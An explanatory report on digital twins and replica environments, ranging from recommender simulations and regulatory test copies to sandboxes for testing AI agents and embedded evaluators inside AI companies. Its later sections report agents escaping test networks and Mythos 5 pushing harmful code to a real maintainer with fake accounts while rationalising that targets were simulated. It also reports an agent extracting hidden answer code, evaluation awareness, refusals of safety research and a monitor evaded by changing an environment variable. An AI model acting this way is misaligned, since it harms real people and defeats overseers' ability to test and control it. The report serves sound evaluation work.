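Here α and β are weights, ε is random noise, and σ turns any number into a probability. If she doesn't skip, the interaction twin draws a watch time, which should be longer if the video matches her tastes, and then determines whether she likes, shares or comments on it. If she watches more than 80% of the video, her recorded tastes move towards it, and she will see more videos like it. If the test audience's engagement rate exceeds 15%, the platform twin shows the video more widely. If the video gets more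 than 100 interactions an hour, the platform twin promotes it across the whole platform.

Formulas like this one determine most of the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues use language models, mainly GPT-4, for tasks that are hard to reduce to a formula, such as inventing users' personas, writing captions, planning what creators will post and predicting which hashtags will become popular. A language model can also choose some users' actions directly. To control costs, the system reuses earlier answers where it can and switches to simple rules when the budget runs low.

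The twin's ranking rules come in a "TikTok-style" version, a version modelled on the Chinese app Kuaishou that gives more weight to social connections, and a mixture of the two. The twin does not copy any particular platform, and because it receives no data from either company, engineers would call it a digital model. Anyone with the software could therefore run it without a platform's permission. In the main experiments, language models cost less than $3 per run on average. If a platform loaded its own ranking rules and user records, the simulation would be much more like a true twin, but an outsider would again need the platform's cooperation.

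### The policies that Zhang and colleagues tried

The first set of experiments tested a planning tool in which GPT-4 wrote three-day posting plans for some or all creators, while any others followed a fixed template. Viewing time barely changed. Revenue from viewers' gifts rose by 3.6%, less than one standard deviation across runs, and was spread somewhat more evenly among creators.

The second set concerned the platform's own decisions about trends. In one version, the platform twin did not intervene. In another, it boosted hashtags that were already rising quickly, which made almost no difference. In the last, it boosted hashtags that GPT-4 predicted would rise. Average watch time per video then increased from 9.66 to 9.79 seconds, or 1.3%, but views became more concentrated. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when views are spread evenly and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all of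 them, rose from 0.886 to 0.964.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the predictions increased engagement without creating a filter bubble, in which users see an ever narrower range of topics. The evidence for this is weak. Their measure of hashtag diversity was 4.469, with a standard deviation of 0.034, under all three policies. This exact agreement suggests that they measured something the policies could not affect, perhaps hashtags on the videos creators posted instead of the videos people watched.

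A regulator would be unlikely to order any of these policies, but the design would also allow researchers to test one that a regulator might order. They could replace the ranking rules with a feed that isn't based on users' profiles, an option the DSA requires large platforms to offer, and see how viewers and creators respond.

### How far the twin's results can be trusted

Zhang and colleagues checked the twin by looking for familiar patterns, such as a few creators earning most of the revenue, rather than by comparing it with a real platform's records. But they had partly built the revenue pattern into the twin by assigning creators to tiers so that a small fraction would produce most of the videos and attract most of the attention.

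In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the results depended heavily on the simulated users. Average watch time fell from about 9.76 to 8.17 seconds, or 16%, when the personas were written by GPT-4 instead of generated from a template. That drop is about twelve times the size of the effect of boosting predicted trends. They acknowledge that they need to adjust the personas and check the totals against platform logs.

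The twin could still be useful for comparing policies, because each comparison uses the same kind of users. One policy might beat another with either set of personas, even if one set watches less under both. But the test combined different personas with different captions, not different policies, so it doesn't show whether policy rankings hold across personas.

The paper's appendix describes another weakness. To decide how well a video suits a viewer, the interaction twin compares her learned tastes with numbers that the program generates at random from details such as the video's keywords and creator. Those numbers have no systematic connection to the ones from which she learned her tastes, so a viewer who came to like pet videos would not reliably watch them for longer. The main text describes a more sensible comparison, but if the appendix is right, the twin is poorly suited to studying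 rabbit holes, in which what people like and what they watch reinforce each other.

### A simulation fitted to posts from X

Fitting a simulation to real data helps, though a good fit can be misleading. In *An Approach to Sociotechnical Transparency of Social Media Algorithms Using Agent-Based Modelling*, Gausen, Guo and Luk collected 150 posts on three topics, and their retweets, from X in February 2023. They simulated 1,500 users and a feed that ranked posts by recency, popularity, shared beliefs and chance. They used a program to search for the mix of these four factors that best reproduced how quickly people had retweeted the real posts.

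The fit was close, with typical errors of 5% to 9% of the range in the data. For posts about the earthquake in Turkey, the best-fitting mix gave 49.8% of the weight to shared beliefs and 42.6% to popularity. For posts about the Brits, a British music awards show, about half the weight went to chance.

"Chance" probably stood in for signals that the simulation left out, since X is unlikely to have ranked posts about an awards show half at random. The close fit shows that these four signals, in this mix, could have produced the retweets, but another set might have fitted just as well. The simulation also relies on assumptions about what people saw in their feeds, because that information is not public.

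Gausen and colleagues say their method is not mature enough for audits or regulation. They also lost the academic API access they had used to collect the data, though the DSA could give researchers a new way to get such data.

### Test copies in competition cases

Regulators are in a stronger position than outside researchers because they can ask a company to provide a test environment for its own algorithm. *The reality gap*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes how this could work under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms.

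In its example, a regulator suspects that an online marketplace ranks its own-brand products above those of other sellers without a good reason (self-preferencing). To check, the regulator needs to see how the algorithm handles realistic searches and purchase histories. Because of privacy rules and costs, the company might supply a test copy with heavily aggregated customer data. The copy could then show less favouritism than the real system.

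A perfect copy of a marketplace isn't realistic, because rankings depend on live advertising auctions, changing prices and customers' reactions, and investigations have deadlines. Oxera therefore suggests measuring how far the test copy differs from the live market. Economists would calculate how much features such as price, seller reputation and platform ownership help predict a product's rank in each. In Oxera's invented example, platform ownership scores 0.35 in the live market but only 0.05 in the test copy, a sign that the copy leaves out something important.

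Such a gap is a useful warning, but it does not identify the cause. Suppose importance means the share of the variation in ranking scores that a feature explains. The algorithm gives own-brand products a bonus b, a fraction p of the products are own-brand, and all other factors contribute a variance of V. If ownership is unrelated to those other factors, its importance is

b²p(1 − p) / (b²p(1 − p) + V)

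Let V be 1 and the own-brand bonus b be 1.47. The importance of ownership is then 0.35 if half the products are own-brand and 0.05 if only 2.5% are. These are Oxera's two numbers. The algorithm and the bonus are the same in both cases, and the importance differs only because the test copy contains fewer own-brand products.

Matching importance scores can also mislead. Because the formula squares b, a penalty for own-brand products gets the same score as a bonus of equal size, so a test copy that pushed these products down could match a live market that pushed them up. A statistical model may also attribute an effect to the wrong feature when features are correlated. If most own-brand products use the company's delivery service, for example, the model may attribute an effect of ownership to delivery, or the reverse.

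Oxera recommends separate checks for different product categories and for combinations of features, such as ownership together with a promotion. These checks would catch some differences that an average hides. An investigator should also change only the ownership label of one product in the test copy and see how far the product moves in the rankings. This measures the bonus directly, as long as the copy runs the company's real ranking code.

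All of these checks depend partly on the company's honesty. The regulator needs good records from the live market to calculate the live score of 0.35, and those records may have to come from the company. A company that knows which features the regulator will compare could also make the test copy match on those features and differ elsewhere, as the bank did when it kept its audited answers and changed the rest.

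### Audits of real records at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

Outsiders have also studied recommendation algorithms using the companies' own records, which avoids having to build a realistic simulation. The Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups, formed after a terrorist attacked two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. In 2023 it worked with OpenMined to give four outside researchers access to data from LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion through PySyft, the software that OpenMined later used in its enclave tests of AI models.

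*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the Dailymotion audit. The company put its data on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data to write their code with. The real data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers proposed a question and explained how their code would answer it. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run, and the researchers received the results without seeing the real data.

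Researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, they also found that 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn's algorithm spread content more evenly. These figures don't explain why the platforms differed. Viewers' tastes may be concentrated too, and people use a video site differently from a professional network.

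OpenDP, which makes privacy software, reports that LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows, each showing the top-ranked post in a user's feed for one session. LinkedIn required differential privacy, which adds random noise to each result so that nobody can learn much about any one person. The company also set a privacy budget, which limited how much the researchers could learn in total.

The noise matters little for large groups but a lot for small ones. Suppose a researcher counts the people who saw a certain kind of post, so each person changes the count by at most one. A common form of differential privacy adds noise with a typical size of 1/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, the count is typically off by about 10. That error is negligible in a count of 100,000, but it could hide a problem that affected 12 people.

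The companies also chose which data to upload and could reject any question, although Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require them to accept important ones. LinkedIn's data covered only the post at the top of each feed. The first phase ended in November 2023. The Paris Peace Forum's *a technical solution for algo transparency* (2025) still describes turning the project into a global research network as an aim for later phases.

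For regular monitoring, querying a company's current records has a clear advantage over studying a copy of its algorithm. A copy can drift from the version in use, according to *OpenMined*, a case study published by the UK government. Querying the records avoids that risk, provided the company keeps adding new data.

### When to use a simulation

If a company has already tried a policy, its own records are usually better evidence than a simulation. Experiments on real users are better still. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* concludes that companies' internal methods are the best ways to study a recommendation system's effects. AlgorithmWatch describes one such experiment at Twitter, which covered several million users and found that the timeline favoured right-wing parties' content in six of seven countries.

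A simulation is useful when nobody has tried the policy, or when trying it on real people would be harmful. It can also help with slow changes that affect everyone. Creators have little reason to change what they make when a platform tests a new feed on 1% of its users, but they may adapt if everyone gets it, which changes what there is to recommend. The small experiment would miss this effect, but researchers can at least explore it with a simulation that includes creators.

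The prediction still depends on the builder's assumptions about how people will react. In Zhang and colleagues' twin, users leave the app when they get bored, so adding some dull videos to the feed would presumably shorten their sessions. But according to internal TikTok documents reported by Der Spiegel in 2021, holding back some interesting videos made the app more addictive. If the documents are right, a twin that assumes bored users leave could predict the opposite of what would happen on TikTok, however many times anyone ran it.

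Researchers can look for this kind of error by changing the doubtful assumptions and checking whether the same policy still performs best. A stronger test is to predict the effects of a real change before seeing them. TikTok may soon provide a good opportunity, because the EU told it in November 2026 to change its feed over a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Researchers could fit a twin to data from before the change and publish its predictions for watch time and the range of topics people see. Checking those predictions would probably require the non-public data that Article 40 now lets researchers request.

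## Replica workplaces for testing AI agents

A replica environment is a copy of an AI agent's workplace in which the real commercial model acts through the ordinary API. When the model outputs a request to open a file or send a message, the evaluator's software carries out the request inside the replica and returns the result, and the model then generates its next action.

How accurate a replica workplace must be depends on what the evaluator is testing. To test whether an agent can do a job, the evaluator needs accurate copies of the things the agent acts on. A test of whether the agent behaves well also requires accurate copies of anything it might inspect to tell whether the situation is real.

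### A digital twin of an X-ray beamline

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York has a replica of the simpler kind. Its synchrotron, a machine that produces very intense X-rays, feeds experimental stations called beamlines, where scientists study materials. Beamline time is scarce and the equipment is expensive, so nobody wants to run untested code on it. *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested code written by language models on a digital twin of one beamline's control logic.

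The twin's simulated devices have the same named settings as the real hardware, such as a motor's position, and keep their state between commands. If a program moves a motor to 5, the next command starts from 5. Code written for the real beamline runs on the twin unchanged. But the twin doesn't generate detector images or model precisely how a sample heats up. It can show that a program sent the right commands in the right order, but not that the experiment would have produced useful data.

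Scientists can also use the twin to check code before a real experiment. For these checks, the twin loads the instrument's latest settings from the beamline's archive, and a scientist can review the simulated run before using the code. Data therefore flow from the instrument to the twin, and a person applies the result to the instrument. This arrangement fits the National Academies' looser definition of a digital twin better than most replicas used to evaluate AI do.

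To score a model, EnvTrace runs its code and a reference solution on the twin. Each run leaves a trace, which is a list of every setting that changed, its new value and the time. A program then lines up the two lists, much as software compares two drafts of a document, and marks wrong values and missing or extra steps. For tasks that don't involve temperature, the score is

score = 0.8m + 0.2t

where m is the share of changes that match in both setting and value, and t measures how closely the timing matches. For tasks with temperature, the weight on m falls to 0.6, and the other 0.2 depends on how well the temperature follows the reference curve.

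In one task, the model had to move a sample by 5.8 and then align it. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, wrote the first command correctly, but for the second it wrote "aligned", which doesn't exist, instead of "align". Half the changes matched and the timing was perfect, so the program scored 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. EnvTrace also reports a stricter accuracy measure, which counts a program as correct only if it passes every check.

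The benchmark has 116 simple tasks and 20 complex ones, which require loops or conditions. Van der Vleuten and colleagues tested 31 models and model variants three times on each task. The table gives some of the averages, in per cent.

| Author of the code | Simple tasks: score | Simple tasks: accuracy | Complex tasks: score | Complex tasks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 98.9 | 95.7 | 90.7 | 48.3 |
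| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.2 | 92.2 | 90.3 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 98.8 | 96.0 | 88.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B (open) | 97.8 | 96.3 | 81.6 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (open) | 52.4 | 39.7 | 49.5 | 10.0 |
| Beamline scientist 1 | – | – | 93.5 | 55.0 |
| Beamline scientist 2 | – | – | 84.6 | 40.0 |

There were only 20 complex tasks, so the 15-point gap in accuracy between the two scientists amounts to three tasks, and the order of the leading models means little. The scientists had also debugged their code on the twin before EnvTrace scored it, which puts the models, the leading ones of 2025, at some disadvantage in the comparison.

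A low score doesn't always mean an error. When asked to measure a grid of points, GPT-5 moved the sample in a zigzag, which saves motor movement, and scored 65%. Athene-v2, an open model, confused moving to a position with moving by a distance, and scored 53%. Starting from zero, it would have taken its fourth measurement at 1.2 mm instead of 0.6 mm. Van der Vleuten and colleagues say that a score below 60% almost always means failure. That threshold separates the good plan from the bad one here, but only narrowly. More reference solutions would help, since EnvTrace uses whichever one gives the model its best score.

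Running the code is still much more informative than comparing it as text. CodeBLEU, a common measure of textual similarity between programs, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Athene-v2 the same average of 57.2% on the complex tasks. When their code was run on the twin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.1% and Athene-v2 scored 58.1%.

The instructions in a replica workplace can matter as much as its devices. With a 2,000-word guide to the beamline, Qwen2.5-Coder scored over 98% on simple tasks, but with a 5,000-word guide that covered more functions it scored 38%. An evaluator who shortens the documentation could badly overestimate how well a small model will do the real job.

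### Copies of Slack, Jira and Google Drive

Office software is easier to copy than a beamline because the copy doesn't have to simulate physics. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes the software company's working copies of the login service Okta, the task tracker Jira, Slack, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. Its engineers build each copy from the service's published interface and known quirks, then compare it with the live service until they stop finding differences. The company says it can run thousands of test scenarios an hour on these copies, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

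StrongDM gives no figures for how closely the copies match the real services. "Until we stop finding differences" is a sensible rule, but its reliability depends on how thoroughly the engineers looked, and they would have to check again whenever Slack or Google changed something. StrongDM also built the copies to test its own software, and some features that are useful for that purpose would be faults in a safety test. For example, StrongDM likes that the copies don't trigger abuse detection. If an agent started downloading every file in a company's Drive, the real service might stop it, but the copy wouldn't.

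### What a digital-twin sandbox adds, and how it fails

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) offers a way to decide what tests in such replicas can prove. It defines an AI sandbox as a controlled environment for testing AI systems at limited risk, with ways to isolate the system, monitor it, intervene and record evidence. Its taxonomy covers simulations, digital twins, security sandboxes, regulatory sandboxes and agent-based sandboxes, and it notes that real sandboxes often combine several of these types.

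Unlike an ordinary simulation, a digital twin is linked to a particular original, which can make the original's behaviour easier to observe. The link also gives attackers more targets, including the data feed, the twin's software and, through the connection, the original. For example, if Brookhaven's archive supplied false settings, the twin could approve a program that was wrong for the beamline's real state.

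Singh and colleagues also warn about attacks on the test evidence. An agent with access to the scoring software or the logs may be able to change its own result. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this in METR's tests when it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The other failure they emphasise is over-claiming, which means treating a good sandbox result as a guarantee about the real world. They use a weakest-link rule to prevent this. A claim needs adequate fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, governance and transfer to the real system, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. Whether a twin is faithful enough depends on the claim. Brookhaven's twin can show that a program moves the right motors, but not that it won't overheat a sample.

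### The UK institute's incident in July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a series of tests in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Containment was the tests' main weakness. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to see what they can do.

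Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent left the simulated network and acted against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

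The institute had left the internet connection on deliberately, but a replica can also be connected to the internet by accident. Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests because someone had misconfigured the test. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

### Replaying the incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case to find out why it had happened. Mythos 5 had said the people it was targeting were simulated, and the AISI researchers wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake.

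Long tasks produce more text than a model can hold at once, so the software around an agent periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers generated such a summary for the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code. They could then edit the summary, give it to a model and let the task continue for up to 50 turns. Another language model, with no internet access, used the original records to invent a plausible response to each command, so the tested model took no real actions.

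The original summary called the people "personas". The researchers replaced such wording with neutral terms throughout, then added up to 16 clarifications, indicating, for example, that the accounts were older than the exercise, that they fell outside the authorised targets, and that the agent was on the live internet. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. In separate conversations, they gave models the same summaries and asked whether an attack would harm a real person.

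After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs. "Continued" here includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one.

GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also often continued after saying, when asked, that this would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued. The results depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between words and actions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

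Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers' projects do. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was made up, although Anthropic had released the model that June. All the clearly invalid reasons favoured the conclusion that let it carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that help it finish a task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

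### What a replay can establish about the original event

The replay is good evidence that the original attack wasn't a fluke. If a model continues in 25 out of 25 runs, its true rate of continuing from that point is at least 89%, with 95% confidence. Anthropic also ran replays from a point in the same record. Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

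The edits also show that a lack of information about the maintainer did not cause the attack. If it had, 16 clarifications should have stopped Mythos 5. An observer with only the original record couldn't have told ignorance from disregard, because that record contains only one version of events.

But the replays start after the agent had already chosen its path, so they measure how readily it continues, not how often it would start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a better figure for how often it would start. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 original runs (21%), and most of those actions were less serious. The replays also can't recreate how the real maintainer or the live internet would have responded later.

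Any outsider could build this kind of replica, but few could have run the same study. AISI had access to the models' full chains of thought and to versions of the models without cyber classifiers. Over the public API, a classifier would probably have stopped many of the runs. Reasoning summaries can also mislead. When the researchers used them, 15% to 45% of records, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue. They think those refusals came from a separate model that writes the summaries, while the agent carried on.

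### Attack rates in 100 invented scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. In each scenario, the agent had an authorised target and a summary of its earlier failed attempts to reach that target. The table shows how often the agent tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise, and its usual reason when it did not.

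| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so | Stated that the replica's responses were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope | 24% |
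| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The two scores of zero have different causes. Opus 5.5 usually judged that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 usually predicted that it would fail, so a more capable model that reasoned the same way as GPT-5.5 might have scored much higher. The score for Opus 4.8 is probably too low as well, because the model ran out of space for its long reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

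### When the model recognises the replica

The last column of the table points to the main objection to replica workplaces. If a model can tell that its surroundings are fake, its behaviour there may be a poor guide to what it does at work.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions a model may have that bias a test in opposite directions. If it thinks its targets are simulated, it may do things to them that it wouldn't do to real people, so the test could exaggerate the danger. If it thinks someone is testing its alignment, it may behave better than usual, as o3 did, and the test could hide the danger. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may therefore be too high, although its attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real.

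Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while later Claude models did so much more often and attacked far less. The drop in attacks may be due to better training, or the models may have become better at spotting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. AISI says it can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment, which seems right on this evidence.

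The problem has since got worse. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure doesn't show how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. But so high a rate makes that effect very hard to measure by comparing runs with and without the suspicion. In a test of 300 runs, the model would not raise the possibility in only 12. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 12, its true failure rate without the suspicion could be as high as 22%.

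OpenAI's models, like Anthropic's, show signs of evaluation awareness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra, which already recognised most of AISI's fabricated responses.

### More realistic settings

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated the work of a coding assistant inside an AI company to see whether models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. They also checked the replica's realism and found that models could not reliably tell its records from those of real deployments.

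Other evaluators should copy that check, because it gives them evidence of realism before they interpret the model's behaviour. They also have to repeat it for each new model. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Stronger models are better at noticing synthetic data, inconsistent tool responses, and obstacles that seem planted to provoke them.

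The computer that hosts the replica can also reveal that even a convincing office is fake, for example if the machine still carries the evaluator's name. In April 2026, AISI reported on an open-source agent that it had placed in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history.

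Connecting replica workplaces to the real internet is the simplest way to make their surroundings realistic, but such a connection made the July incident possible. Anthropic says AISI no longer does this by default. Evaluators therefore have to imitate the parts of the internet an agent might check, and an agent that runs enough checks will eventually find something missing.

### Replaying real tasks

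Evaluators can also start from records of real work, which already contain the untidy details that are hard to invent. AISI's replay did this, and it seems to have helped. In just 9% of runs, Mythos 5 considered whether the responses were simulated, and models generally raised the question less often than in the 100 invented scenarios. The exception was GPT-6 Astra, which suspected the replay so often that the researchers left the model out of their main comparison.

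A replica that starts from a real record can still become unrealistic, because it has to generate the responses once the agent does something that isn't in the record. OpenAI found that inconsistencies in generated responses can reveal that a conversation is simulated, even when the simulation is based on real, anonymised conversations. Outsiders also have trouble getting access to records. AISI could replay its own test, but records of ordinary customers' work belong to the developer or the customer.

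As a baseline, Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurement that models suspected a simulation in 0.76% of real internal use. Mythos 5 also wrongly suspected a simulation in July, when it was dealing with real people, and the results were much worse. A model's claim that its surroundings are fake is therefore weak evidence that it would behave well in real ones. AISI recommends that evaluators take bad behaviour in a replica seriously even when the model says nothing is real. Good behaviour deserves less trust if the model suspected a test, since that suspicion is often missing in real use.

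### Measuring the suspicion directly

Evaluators who can't prevent a model from recognizing a test can try to measure how often it does. An outsider with only API access can ask the model after a run what it thinks the task was for. Mythos 5 identified an alignment test in 45% of such answers, although it had raised the idea in only 2% of its reasoning. From the API alone, the outsider can't tell whether the model suspected a test during the run without saying so or whether the question prompted the idea.

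Internal measurements have a better chance of giving evaluators what they need than a count of remarks about testing. According to cheema, Anthropic scored Claude Mythos 5.2's test awareness by having an investigator with interpretability tools examine each record of a simulated audit and a judge rate the evidence from 1 to 10. Records that scored 6 or more counted as test-aware. The resulting 43% can't be compared directly with AISI's 96%, because the two figures come from different tests and count different things.

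Anthropic could test whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse by suppressing it and rerunning the same scenarios, as it did with Mythos Preview. An outside evaluator could build the same scenarios, but would need access to the model's activations to suppress the awareness.

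## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

A company can let evaluators work inside it instead of sending them a copy of a model. An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has a company laptop, uses the company's internal systems, reads its records and questions its staff, much as an employee could.

Interest in placing evaluators inside AI companies grew after July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through APIs before release. Such tests reveal little about a company's internal monitoring and containment, which failed in the July incident.

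### What the companies promised

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access.

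Six days later, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

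The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to put technical controls on its models, have an internal team check them, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to do the same, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the document does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. A company could therefore keep its promise to hire an auditor while giving that auditor much less than Amodei and Altman had offered.

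### The agreements so far

The table covers two pilots from before the pledges and the main agreements made since. Anthropic's October terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The information on OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, comes from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo Research's terms come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

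| Evaluator and company | People and time | What they can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Findings, with redactions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | One person each, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary; they could not disclose redactions |
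| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Findings without approval; METR can publicly question redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, October 2026 | – | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding because it is unfavourable |

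OpenAI signed agreements with three other evaluators in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

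thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. OpenAI chooses the access to suit each project, whereas an employee-like evaluator could follow a problem from one project into another. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer, although Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

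### Claims that a copy of the model cannot settle

Apollo's work at OpenAI shows which questions require an evaluator inside the company. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider with a good copy of the model could test whether it misbehaves under pressure, but would need training records to check what it was rewarded for, logs to check how it behaved during internal use, and the company's own monitors to check what they would detect.

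Charnock and colleagues focus on similar claims about companies' internal use of AI:

| Claim | Evidence from inside the company | What a copy of the model could show |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors cover the riskiest agents | The live monitoring system, its routing rules and agent logs | Nothing about coverage |
| Someone reviews warnings in time | Review queues, incident logs and interviews | Nothing about review |
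| Agents cannot get credentials or computing power they were not given | Sandboxes, permission settings and access records | Whether the model tries to escape from a replica |
| Training did not encourage deception | Earlier checkpoints, training tasks and reward settings | How the finished model behaves |
| Current safety methods will work on the next models | Unpublished experiments and researchers' forecasts | How well they worked on this model |

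Monitoring is a good example, because several things have to go right before it prevents harm. The chance that a company catches a harmful action in time is

P(monitored) × P(flagged, if monitored) × P(reviewed in time, if flagged)

Suppose monitors cover 95% of harmful actions and staff review 70% of the resulting flags in time. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR result in which monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read the agent's reasoning, and 52% when they could not. At those catch rates, the company would stop about 53% of harmful actions if its monitors could read the reasoning and 35% if they could not. An evaluator who tested only the monitor would miss the harmful actions that go unmonitored and the flags that staff don't review in time.

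Average coverage can also be misleading. OpenAI reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. At Anthropic, METR's researcher found that changing one environment variable, a setting on the computer that runs the agent, made the agent's traffic look as if it came from somewhere else, so the monitors ignored it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

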